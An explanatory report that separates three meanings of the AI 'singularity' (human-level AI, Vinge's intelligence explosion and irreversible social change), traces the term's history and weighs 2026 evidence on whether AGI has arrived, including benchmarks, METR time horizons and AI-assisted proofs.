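# Strong AI, the Vingean Singularity and Strossian singularities: three separate claims about the future of AI

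## What are the three claims, and why do they share a name?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical turning point at which technology, usually artificial intelligence (AI), transforms the world faster or more deeply than people can follow. Writers have discussed it since the 1950s without agreeing on what it is. "The singularity is near" may mean that machines will soon match human intelligence, that AI will soon design better AI in an accelerating loop, or that technology will soon change life greatly and irreversibly. One of these claims can be true while another is false.

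In July 2026 Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, said on a podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity". Quiroz-Gutierrez defined the singularity in Fortune as the threshold at which AI surpasses humans (*Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, 2026). Zahn explained the remark as a claim that AI can now improve itself (*OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*, 2026).

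Whether Altman was right depended on the definition. The Jerusalem Post's *Has the AI Singularity Already Arrived?* (2026) defined the singularity as the moment when AI gets better results than people do. It reported that Yaniv Romano, a professor at the Technion in Israel, thought the singularity might have come, because AI models can solve mathematical problems that humans cannot. Riemer and Peter (2026), in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*, said Altman was wrong. Their definition requires machine intelligence to exceed human intelligence and repeatedly improve itself. They argued that a language model's internal parameters stay fixed while it runs, and that a smarter model requires a new training run, which humans set up.

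Both tests are open to question. Beating people at mathematics falls far short of matching them at everything. Riemer and Peter use an unusually strict test for self-improvement, though they grant that AI models generate training data and write code for the systems around them. Most people would call it self-improvement if AI did a growing share of the work on its successors, even if no model ever edited itself while running.

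Altman's own usage has changed. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman (2025) wrote that humanity was already "past the event horizon". A year later he said the world was inside the singularity. *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) reported that in December 2026 he placed it "on the eve". If these remarks all described one event, they would be in the wrong order. They make more sense as remarks about different things, because in the December interview Altman was talking about full recursive self-improvement, which he treated as a step nobody had yet taken.

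### The claims in plain words

**Strong AI**, as a claim about the future, means that people will build a machine that matches human intelligence over the whole range of intellectual work that people do. It is also called "human-level AI" or, more usually today, "artificial general intelligence" (AGI). The philosopher John Searle used "strong AI" for a different thesis, that a suitably programmed computer would really have a mind. The claim about the future concerns only ability, so it could be true even if Searle's thesis is false.

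**The Vingean Singularity** is named after Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer. It is the claim that greater-than-human intelligence will arrive and produce still greater intelligence, and that change will then exceed humans' ability to predict it. The mechanism is recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops better AI, which is then better at developing AI. If this process speeds up with each round and leaves human intelligence far behind, it is called an intelligence explosion. The result would be superintelligence, an intellect that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field.

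**A Strossian singularity** is any technological change so deep that society cannot return to its earlier state, whether or not AI causes it. The switch from foraging to farming is a candidate, because foraging could not feed the populations that farming supports. The label is rare, and this report uses it as a working name for a broad sense of "singularity" that readers associate with the novelist Charles Stross.

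| Claim | What it is about | Once or many times? | Does it need AI? | What would show it false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong AI | A machine's ability | Once, when the first machine reaches the human level | Yes, by definition | At the forecast date, machines still cannot do some broad kind of human intellectual work |
| Vingean Singularity | A process | Once | Usually, though enhanced human minds could also start it | Smarter-than-human minds exist, but they do not speed up progress, or people can still predict it |
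| Strossian singularity | A society | Many times | No | The society gives up the technology and resumes its earlier way of life |

The second row includes "usually" because Vinge (2010), in *The Technological Singularity*, wrote that people might "create (or become)" creatures who surpass humans in every intellectual respect. A sufficiently improved human brain would therefore also qualify.

The last column depends on dates. No number of disappointments can refute a forecast of strong AI that has no date attached. Vinge did give dates, saying in 1993 that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. The "no way back" in Strossian claims covers all later time, so evidence for it builds up slowly, but a single real return would refute it.

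### How one word came to cover them

The earliest known use of "singularity" in this context is in a memorial essay, *John von Neumann*, in which Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with the mathematician, who had died the year before. They had discussed the accelerating progress of technology and the changes it was making in human life. Ulam wrote that both seemed to be leading towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. The whole record of the conversation is that one sentence, in Ulam's words. It doesn't mention machine intelligence, although von Neumann worked on computing machines and the theory of automata. Of the three claims, the Strossian one is closest to what Ulam described.

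In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". Vinge first applied von Neumann's word, "singularity", to something like this event in *Omni* in 1983. Vinge developed the idea at greater length in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), written for a NASA-sponsored symposium, which forecast that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly after. Later writers often credit Vinge with coining the term, but Ulam's sentence is decades older, so it is more accurate to credit Vinge with tying the word to superhuman intelligence.

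Fiction again broadened the idea. Vinge's paper cites Greg Bear's *Blood Music*, in which biology turns humans into something else without any help from computers. SF Encyclopedia's *Singularity* follows the idea through novels by Vinge, Ken MacLeod and Stross. The entry also records the view that some version of the singularity has already happened, because earlier cultures could not have predicted today's life of phones and networks.

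Popular futurism broadened the word's meaning further. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil defined the Singularity as a period of technological change so fast and deep that human life "will be irreversibly transformed". Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* quotes this definition. AI is central to Kurzweil's forecasts, but his definition would fit a revolution in medicine just as well.

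AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles on AI risk, describes the term "singularity" as inconsistently used and no longer common among researchers who work on keeping AI in line with human intentions. The heads of AI companies brought it back. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reported that Elon Musk declared "We are in the Singularity" because AI is already superhuman at many things. But Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, prefers the term "the AI exponential".

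### Singularities in mathematics and physics

A singularity in mathematics is a point where a function stops behaving normally, often because its value runs off to infinity. Growth can do this. Sandberg (2010), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, discusses a simple equation from growth economics, in which the rate at which knowledge X grows depends on how much knowledge there already is:

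X′ = g · X^φ

If φ equals 1, X grows exponentially, becoming enormous but staying finite at every date. If φ is greater than 1, X reaches infinity at a definite date. For example, if φ is 2 and X starts out growing at 2% a year, the first doubling takes 25 years, the second 12.5 and the third 6.25, so infinitely many doublings fit into the first 50 years.

Sandberg lists "infinite progress" among the meanings of "singularity" and adds that few people, if any, find it plausible. The usual interpretation is that such an equation may describe growth well for a time, until something the model leaves out takes over near the critical date. Sandberg complains that the word has led critics to assume a literal infinity and dismiss the whole subject as unphysical. None of the three claims requires an infinity, and exponential growth, the kind that popular forecasts most often invoke, has no singular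 point.

Ulam's phrase "essential singularity" is also a term in complex analysis for a point near which a function neither settles towards a value nor heads steadily to infinity. Ulam did not explain whether von Neumann meant it that way, but a page later he described von Neumann's habit of forecasting from history as "a sort of analytic continuation", the technique of extending a function beyond the region where its values are known. Such an extension cannot pass through a singular point. If von Neumann had this in mind, a singularity in history would be a point where extrapolation from the past fails, which is close to Vinge's idea. This is a guess, since Ulam did not connect the two phrases.

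The other source of the metaphor is the black hole. Vinge's 1983 article compared the coming transition to the knotted space-time at a black hole's centre, where, in theory, density and the curvature of space-time become infinite. An event horizon surrounds this singularity, and nothing inside the horizon can escape, not even light. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, uses the horizon to explain why a singularity would be a break in history, since nobody outside can see past it and whatever crosses it cannot come back.

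Those two properties probably explain much of why the word spread. Vinge's point about prediction matches the inability to see in, and the Strossian point about irreversibility matches the inability to get out. Strong AI is a level of ability and has neither property. It seems to have picked up the name because people expect it to lead to the other two.

The analogy with physics is still loose. A reader of the *FAI FAQ draft*, an introductory text on the singularity, objected that physics works well at an event horizon and breaks down only at or near the singularity itself. A deeper mismatch is that a black hole has the same horizon for everyone outside it, whereas a limit on prediction depends on who is predicting. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1997) made this point in an online discussion, writing that if the singularity is the point past which prediction becomes meaningless, it would not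 occur for anyone who found a way to predict something meaningful, however explosive the change.

### Earlier attempts to sort the meanings

Bostrom returned to the problem in *Comments on Vinge's Singularity* (1998), which separated three ideas: extremely fast technological development (Verticality), the creation of superhuman intelligence (Superintelligence), and a future that cannot be forecast (Unpredictability). Vinge seemed to believe all three. Bostrom asked whether, if the first two came true and the third failed, there would have been no singularity or one whose nature Vinge had mistaken. He called this a purely verbal question but one worth settling, and regretted that some people had built unpredictability into the definition. If nothing can be known about the world after the singularity, there is no reason to try to steer towards a good version of it.

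In the best-known classification, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) described three schools of thought and gave each a core claim and a bolder "strong claim".

- *Accelerating change.* Technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. The strong claim is that progress follows smooth curves, which allow fairly precise forecasts of when new technologies will arrive. Yudkowsky names Kurzweil as an advocate.
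- *Event horizon.* Minds smarter than human ones will make the future different in kind. The strong claim is that it will be absolutely unpredictable, because predicting a smarter mind takes a mind at least as smart. This is Vinge's school.
- *Intelligence explosion.* Intelligence produces technology, so technology that improves intelligence closes a loop. The strong claim is that each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, and the process surges to superintelligence. Here Yudkowsky lists Good and himself.

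Yudkowsky argued that the core claims support one another, while the strong claims tend to conflict. For example, a forecaster who extends today's trend in computer chips to 2099 assumes that the future stays predictable after smarter-than-human AI arrives, which contradicts the strong event-horizon claim. The forecaster also assumes that such AI does not speed up progress, which contradicts the strong intelligence-explosion claim.

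Sandberg's longer list has nine meanings. Besides accelerating change, the intelligence explosion and the prediction horizon, it includes self-improving technology, the emergence of superintelligence, a phase transition to new forms of organisation, a crisis caused by growing complexity, the inflexion point at which progress begins to slow, and infinite progress. Sandberg found three main groupings, much the same as Yudkowsky's, and credited Bostrom with noticing them first. He also warned that writers conflate things that are likely to happen in parallel but need not.

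Eden instead looked for what the accounts have in common. He held that every careful account of a singularity by the middle of this century combines acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. He still found an ambiguity, because the superintelligence could be artificial or belong to enhanced humans, and people tend to fear the first prospect and welcome the second.

The Vingean Singularity fits all of this work well. It combines Yudkowsky's event horizon with the intelligence explosion and is close to Eden's whole formula. It also gives a definite answer to Bostrom's question. If AI rapidly surpassed human intelligence but human forecasters could still predict what would happen, there would be an intelligence explosion but no Vingean Singularity.

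The other two claims don't fit neatly into the older classifications. None of the three classifications counts human-level AI as a singularity in its own right. The nearest entry, Sandberg's emergence of superintelligence, requires more than human-level ability. Many newspaper readers encountered something like the ability reading in 2026, so it needs its own category. The Strossian sense resembles Sandberg's phase transition, but Eden's formula excludes it by requiring superintelligence. That requirement fits poorly with von Neumann's remark, which Eden calls the canonical definition, because the remark describes acceleration and discontinuity but doesn't mention superintelligence.

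The table has no row for accelerating change, which Yudkowsky treats as a separate school. It is a claim about speed, and change at any speed can be reversible or permanent. Leaving it out makes some statements harder to classify. In a lecture to an International Monetary Fund audience, printed in *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said that "the singularity is here" and that the most important implication was that science as a whole would speed up. Faster science fits the Vingean claim if AI's discoveries are used to build better AI and progress becomes too fast to predict. It fits the Strossian claim if societies come to depend on the results and cannot give them up. It could also fit neither claim.

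## What counts as human-level AI, and has it arrived?

A chatbot's fluent answers can look like evidence both for strong AI, which concerns only ability, and for Searle's separate thesis about minds.

### Searle's claim and the forecasters' claim

Searle set out the thesis he called "strong AI" in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) and contrasted it with "weak AI", which treats the computer as a tool for studying the mind. If the strong AI thesis were true, a computer with the right program would understand a story in the same sense that a human reader does.

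Searle attacked this thesis with a thought experiment, the Chinese room. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. He follows the rules, matching symbols by their shapes, and passes out answers that native speakers take for a fluent speaker's. He still understands no Chinese. A computer also handles symbols by shape alone, Searle argued, so running the right program can't be enough for understanding. The best-known objection, the systems reply, is that the man is only one part of the system, as a processor is one part of a computer, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Defenders of the systems reply think this argument assumes its conclusion.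 On their view, the man's brain would be running a second mind, and his failure to notice it is weak evidence that it isn't there.

Forecasters do not need to resolve this argument. The thought experiment assumes that the room answers as well as a native speaker, so it gives no reason to expect a machine's answers to be worse. A machine that passed every test of ability would not affect Searle's argument either.

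According to *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site Huxiu, the physicist Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in 1997 in a paper on military technology that almost nobody noticed. A few years later, a group of researchers looking for a book title arrived at the phrase independently, when Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested adding the word "general". They wanted to return to the field's original ambition, because people were by then applying "artificial intelligence" to chess programs and spam filters. The new name described a goal but didn't define a threshold for reaching it, so later writers had to supply their own.

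### Four definitions and their thresholds

*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the "versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult" in cognitive work, and proposes a way to measure it. The measure is based on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, the standard psychological model of human intelligence, which divides intelligence into broad abilities such as reasoning, memory, knowledge and processing speed. The AI takes versions of the tests that psychologists give to people. Ten abilities each count for a tenth of the total score, and 100% means AGI. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored a little under 60%. One major weakness was that the models could not store what they had learned in long-term memory.

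An average can hide a gap like that. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) argues that general intelligence requires sufficiency in every ability, since a person with a severe deficit in one usually struggles in daily life. It replaces the ordinary average of the n ability scores s₁ to sₙ with a family of averages:

AGI_p = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores count for more. At p = 0 the formula becomes the geometric mean, so a single zero makes the total zero. A machine with 100% in nine abilities and 0% in the tenth would therefore score 90% with p = 1 and 0% with p = 0. Choosing p means deciding how far a strength can make up for a weakness, and we can't make that decision from the test results alone.

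OpenAI's charter sets an economic test that also requires autonomy. It defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a framework for judging claims about AGI, points out that the well-educated-adult definition, by contrast, omits independent action and leaves open whether performing well when prompted by a person is enough.

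For several years a lot of money depended on the economic definition, because the arrival of AGI would have ended some of Microsoft's rights under its partnership with OpenAI. Huxiu's *事实上，AGI不会按照我们想象的方式到来* (2026) describes how the companies removed this condition. In October 2025 they agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to confirm any declaration of AGI. In April 2026 they switched to fixed end dates of 2030 for OpenAI's payments to Microsoft and 2032 for Microsoft's licence. So no panel now has to decide whether "most economically valuable work" includes jobs such as nursing and plumbing.

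Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a scale instead of a single threshold. They separate performance (how well a system does a task compared with people) from generality (the range of tasks on which it does that well). *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) lists the thresholds. A "Competent" AGI performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, an "Expert" at the 90th and a "Virtuoso" at the 99th, while a "Superhuman" one outperforms everyone. Systems from around 2024 reached only "Emerging", the level below these. AlphaGo counts as a narrow Virtuoso because it plays only Go.

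The second level is harder to reach than it looks because it compares the machine with *skilled* adults. The machine has to match the median translator at translation and the median lawyer at law, and hardly any well-educated adult could do both. But it only has to succeed at "most tasks", so it can fail at some, which the well-educated-adult definition does not allow.

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, and he objects to measuring skill itself. On this view, a high score on familiar tasks is weak evidence of intelligence, because the system's training may have covered them.

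Some definitions are much more demanding. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) lists one that requires an AI to perform every human cognitive skill better than the smartest humans. No human meets that standard, which is close to superintelligence.

### GPT-6 Astra against the definitions

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia said "AGI has arrived". The AGI Society, a research body, noted in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither of them named a definition or a test. It compared the model with the tests that researchers had proposed and observed that none of those tests is generally accepted.

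One of the oldest tests is Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation. For that test, AGI Society relied on evidence from earlier GPT models. The most revealing results for Astra itself came from ARC-AGI-3, which fits Chollet's definition. This test puts an agent into unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions. The agent has to explore, infer the goal, work out how the environment behaves and plan its moves. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, it reported in *ARC-AGI-3* that people could solve every environment and that leading models scored under 1%.

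Six months later Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with an adapted one. The runs differed only in the harness, which is the software that shows the model each new situation and carries out its chosen move. ARC Prize's standard harness treats all companies' models alike, while the adapted one preserves the OpenAI model's reasoning from one request to the next. Astra needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. In November its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% with the standard harness and 100% with the adapted one, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

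The adapted figure seems fairer for comparing models with people, because human players keep their working memory between moves. The standard figure is better for comparing one company's model with another's. Neither figure shows whether AGI has arrived, and ARC Prize warns against treating even a near-perfect score as proof that it has.

The other definitions are harder to apply because, as AGI Society found, nobody has tested Astra directly on several of the proposed dimensions of intelligence. On long-term memory, Huxiu reported that Astra invented its own notation for keeping track of unfamiliar environments but discarded it when the task ended, so nothing built up from one task to the next. Astra also does not seem to meet the economic definition. Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, called it "proto-AGI" and found no public evidence that it beats people at most economically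 valuable work.

| Definition | Threshold | Evidence on GPT-6 Astra | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation game (Turing) | A judge cannot tell the machine from a person | Results from earlier GPT models | Probably |
| Efficient learning (Chollet) | Learns new skills as efficiently as people | 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with the adapted harness, 62.7% with the standard one | Within a single task, yes |
| Well-educated adult (Hendrycks and colleagues) | 100% across ten abilities | Does not carry what it learns from one task to the next | Probably not |
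| "Competent" AGI (Morris and colleagues) | Median skilled adult at most tasks | Strong on work with checkable answers, weaker on open-ended work | Disputed |
| OpenAI's charter | Outperforms people at most economically valuable work | No public evidence of this | No |

### How long a task can AI finish?

The best-known measure of progress towards human-level AI is the time horizon, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. AI agents then attempt the same tasks, six times each. For each agent, METR fits a curve that relates its chance of success to the time that people needed. In one convenient form the curve is:

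P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the agent's 50% horizon, the value of t at which its chance of success is one half. The horizon therefore measures task difficulty in units of human time, not how long the agent can work without supervision. When agents finish a task, they usually do so several times faster than people.

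*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports METR's results on a new, harder set of tasks. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. For the best public models, it is now up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and it doubles about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

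METR's estimate of how quickly time horizons double is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data, accounting for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times contain a systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another. This is a greater concern for the new tasks because most of their human times are estimates (Faisal, 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*).

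The same proportional increase in task length can also add more difficulty at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated horizons for 26 AIs on 228 tasks without assuming a straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the rapid early progress on METR's chart may have come from crossing this easy stretch, which current models are well beyond.

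The choice of 50% matters more for anyone who asks whether a machine can replace a worker. Huxiu gives GPT-6 Astra a horizon of 12 hours at 50% reliability and 70 minutes at 80%. Few employers would keep a worker who failed at half of all jobs that take a day and a half, however well they did the rest. Putting Huxiu's two figures into the formula gives a β of about 0.6 and a 95% horizon of roughly five minutes. The five-minute figure is only an illustration, because it falls in the range where Fithian found the curve unreliable. METR doesn't publish horizons at very high reliability, which would take many more short tasks to measure.

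### Mathematics, where a computer can check the answer

The most impressive evidence for human-level AI in 2026 came from mathematics. OpenAI announced in September that an internal model more capable than GPT-6 Astra had solved the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to AGI Society, Astra put the proof into formal language and verified it.

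In November AI systems helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the zeros of a function that governs how the prime numbers are spread. It had been open for 167 years. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) listed the proof among several results from a single ten-day period. Another was a pair of near-simultaneous proofs in complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem needs. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, describes how Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture that had been open since the late 1970s and is an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem.

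A computer checked the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and both proofs that VP ≠ VNP have versions written for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof against the rules of logic. Readers need only confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem, without having to trust the AI company or follow the reasoning. This makes the mathematical results unusually strong evidence of ability. They would be remarkable achievements for any human mathematician, and they refute the idea that AI can only recombine answers people have already found.

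These achievements are weaker evidence of *general* ability, partly because AI training favours tasks whose answers are easy to check. Developers train models by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. This works best where a program can mark the answers instantly, as in mathematics and coding. It is hard to use where success is vague or slow to appear, so results in mathematics may be poor evidence of ability at such work. VentureBeat added that human researchers still chose the problems, supplied the initial strategies and had to make sense of the results. The achievements also came from more than one system, and nobody has shown that the model that solved Navier–Stokes would do well at everything else.

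### Work without a checkable answer

METR's November update included a few tasks that call for judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers, who judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The models are improving, though. METR rated Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on the design task, whereas a year earlier every model was "clearly below" it. There are too few tasks of this kind to show a reliable trend.

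Epoch AI, a research group, gave six models real tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two models in the title, which lead Epoch's index of overall AI capability.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which examined how the company's researchers use coding agents, shows a similar unevenness. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail at 75% of complex coding tasks related to running models. If METR's 27-hour horizon applied to this work, agents would finish far more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks. The 50% horizon on OpenAI's own research seems to be about three hours or a little less.

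The writer Ramez Naam finds a much larger gap at 80% reliability. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared data from OpenAI and Google with horizons extrapolated from METR's chart, and found the extrapolated figures 33 and 41 times too long. Faisal gives Naam's real-work horizons as about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. One objection is that some of the tasks may have been impossible. This matters at 80% reliability, because if nobody can do a fifth of the tasks in a collection, hardly any agent will reach 80% on it. Impossible tasks affect the comparison at 50% less, and the gap there is closer to tenfold, which is still large and in the same direction as the results from METR and Epoch.

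### Has human-level AI arrived?

People who think human-level AI has arrived rely mainly on its breadth. A single model can write software, prove theorems, draft a contract and learn an unfamiliar game faster than most people, and no person has ever been competent at so many things. Versions of this argument predate current models. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) recounts that Bubeck and colleagues saw "sparks" of general intelligence in GPT-4 because it could solve new problems in mathematics, coding, medicine and law. Human abilities are uneven too, and a brilliant surgeon who can't do algebra still counts as generally intelligent. If a machine had to have no weaknesses to count as human-level, it would be far beyond human level by the time it qualified.

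Brockman's version is partly historical. Bauschard reads it as saying that the "AGI era" may have begun as the smartphone era did, with a first product that lacked much of what later ones could do. That could well be right, but it is a different claim from saying that Astra matches people in every area. Huang's statement deserves somewhat less weight because the post containing it also advertised how many Nvidia chips had trained the model and how many more were on the way.

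People who think human-level AI has not arrived can accept all of the mathematics and still argue that the remaining weaknesses are in abilities almost every job needs: reliability, judgment, and learning from experience over months. Huxiu describes a shop in San Francisco that an AI ran by itself. The AI fell behind with the rent, approved staff leave without thinking and lost $62,000 in four months. One shop is weak evidence, since many human owners have done worse. The failures at METR, Epoch and OpenAI are better evidence because they cover many tasks and several models. METR (2026) also judged that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research, despite a substantial improvement on tasks with checkable answers.

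Huxiu also argues that the dispute shows AGI has not arrived, since a machine that had really reached that level would end the dispute. This is unconvincing, because people who disagree about how to define AGI can keep disagreeing long after a machine has met every definition.

Much of the disagreement is of that sort. Two people can agree about every test result and still reach opposite verdicts if one compares Astra with an average adult and the other compares it with the median professional in each field. The same can happen if they disagree about whether strength in mathematics makes up for poor memory, or whether physical work counts. The ARC-AGI-3 scores raise a similar question about whether to judge the model alone or together with the software that preserves its reasoning. Huxiu's article on AGI's arrival argues for judging whole systems, since human intelligence also depends on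 writing, calculators and institutions. That seems reasonable for anyone interested in practical effects, provided that the system doesn't include a human expert who does the hard part.

If strong AI means matching people over the whole range of intellectual work, it had not arrived by December 2026. The open-ended results are direct evidence against it under any choice of harness or scoring rule. Whether AI meets the looser standard of matching the median skilled adult at *most* tasks is uncertain, because too little has been measured. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), from Google DeepMind, says that existing benchmarks neither cover the breadth of human cognition nor compare machines with people robustly.

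Other disagreements are factual and would remain even if everyone used the same definition. One is whether skill at checkable tasks will carry over to judgment. Another is how much of the gap on real work comes from missing context. METR warns that its human testers lacked context for each task, like new hires, so an experienced insider might finish a two-hour task much faster. Epoch sets its standard by employees who know the organisation. A capable person might also miss that standard in their first week, but would usually meet it after a few months. Whether a model could do the same depends on its ability to keep what it learns. Testing that would require following one system through months of the same job and comparing it with a human newcomer doing the same work.

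## What did Vinge predict, and how does it differ from Good's intelligence explosion?

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, I. J. Good (1965) asked what would follow from a machine far more intelligent than any human, without addressing what counts as human-level AI. He thought human survival depended on building such a machine early. Vernor Vinge later made Good's argument one part of a larger forecast.

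### Good's argument, step by step

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Spelled out in full, the argument goes like this:

1. The machine does every kind of intellectual work far better than any person.
2. Designing machines is a kind of intellectual work.
3. The machine therefore designs machines better than any person can.
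4. People managed to design this machine, so a better designer can produce a better one.
5. The new machine is a better designer again, and the process repeats.

The result is the intelligence explosion. Good added that people would never need to invent anything else, as long as the first machine was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

The definition is stricter than the argument needs. A machine that wrote bad poetry but was very good at designing machines could start the same process. Good's earlier version of the argument, in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), required only a machine "good enough" to design a better one.

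Steps 1 to 3 are hard to dispute, but step 4 is less secure. Good compared the machine with individuals, but producing a modern computer takes thousands of engineers, with laboratories and factories. A machine could outperform each engineer without outperforming all of them together. Good could reply that the machine would *far* surpass any individual and that its owners could run many copies.

Step 5 depends on a premise that Good left out, that each improvement makes the next one at least as easy. The new machine is a better designer, but it may also be harder to improve. Suppose the first redesign adds 10% of the original machine's ability, the second adds 5%, the third 2.5% and so on. Each machine is better than the last and the redesigning never stops, but the total gain never reaches 20%.

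Good had considered something similar in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). He imagined engineers building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then one with that of a baby, and then, for a little more money, a baby Newton. They would educate it, teach it how it worked and ask it to design a larger and more economical machine. He accepted that machine intelligence might have a "ceiling", perhaps because very large brains become impossible to organise, but he thought it "odds on" that there was none. Human brains might have stopped growing for reasons that don't apply to machines, such as the risk of making people top-heavy. In case there was a ceiling, he put his hopes in specially bred human geniuses. But progress could become extremely slow even without a ceiling, so ruling one out would not supply the missing premise.

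### The three parts of Vinge's forecast

In *Technological Singularity*, a slightly revised version of the NASA paper, Vinge (1993) wrote that Good had "captured the essence of the runaway". Vinge's own forecast has three parts. It begins more broadly than Good's, with the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence, continues with the runaway, and ends more disturbingly, with the failure of prediction.

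Vinge listed four ways superhuman intelligence could arise. Computers might become superhumanly intelligent, or a large network might do so together with its users. The connection between a person and a computer might become so close that the pair counted as superhuman. Biologists might find ways to improve the human brain. Vinge called the work on networks and interfaces "Intelligence Amplification" and thought it was probably a much easier route than AI, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in building a human mind. He guessed that even in 1993, someone with a PhD and a good workstation could get top marks on any written intelligence test. In a later interview with Richard Marshall, he added a fifth route, "Digital Gaia", in which the network of tiny processors inside everyday objects becomes a superhuman being.

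The Singularity therefore does not strictly need strong AI, though in practice the routes to it are hard to separate. For example, people and models shared the work on the mathematical proofs of 2026, so those proofs are evidence for the amplification of human intelligence as well as for AI.

Vinge's argument for a runaway also differs from Good's in being mainly about speed. People can solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection because they can try out ideas in their heads, while natural selection has to test changes on real animals. Vinge expected that machines able to run such simulations even faster would bring a similar jump in speed. The resulting progress would include creating even more intelligent minds, in even less time.

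The economist Robin Hanson organised the most careful early criticism of these ideas, *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson, 1998). He invited 34 people to comment. Thirteen did, and Vinge answered them.

Hanson took Vinge to mean that progress speeds up with the speed of the processors that do the thinking, and objected that this doesn't fit history well. Progress accelerated enormously over the past hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed. Computers became vastly faster during the twentieth century without much effect on economic growth. Hanson also doubted the premise missing from Good's argument. Students learn the most valuable things first, so extra schooling eventually brings smaller benefits. Chip designers had better computers every year, but chips kept improving at a steady rate because the design problems also got harder.

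Hal Finney, a programmer who joined the discussion, replied to the point about computers that machines might still be doing too little of the world's thinking for their speed to matter. That was a reasonable reply in 1998, but it will no longer apply once AI does a large share of research. If progress does not speed up then, Hanson's objection will be much stronger.

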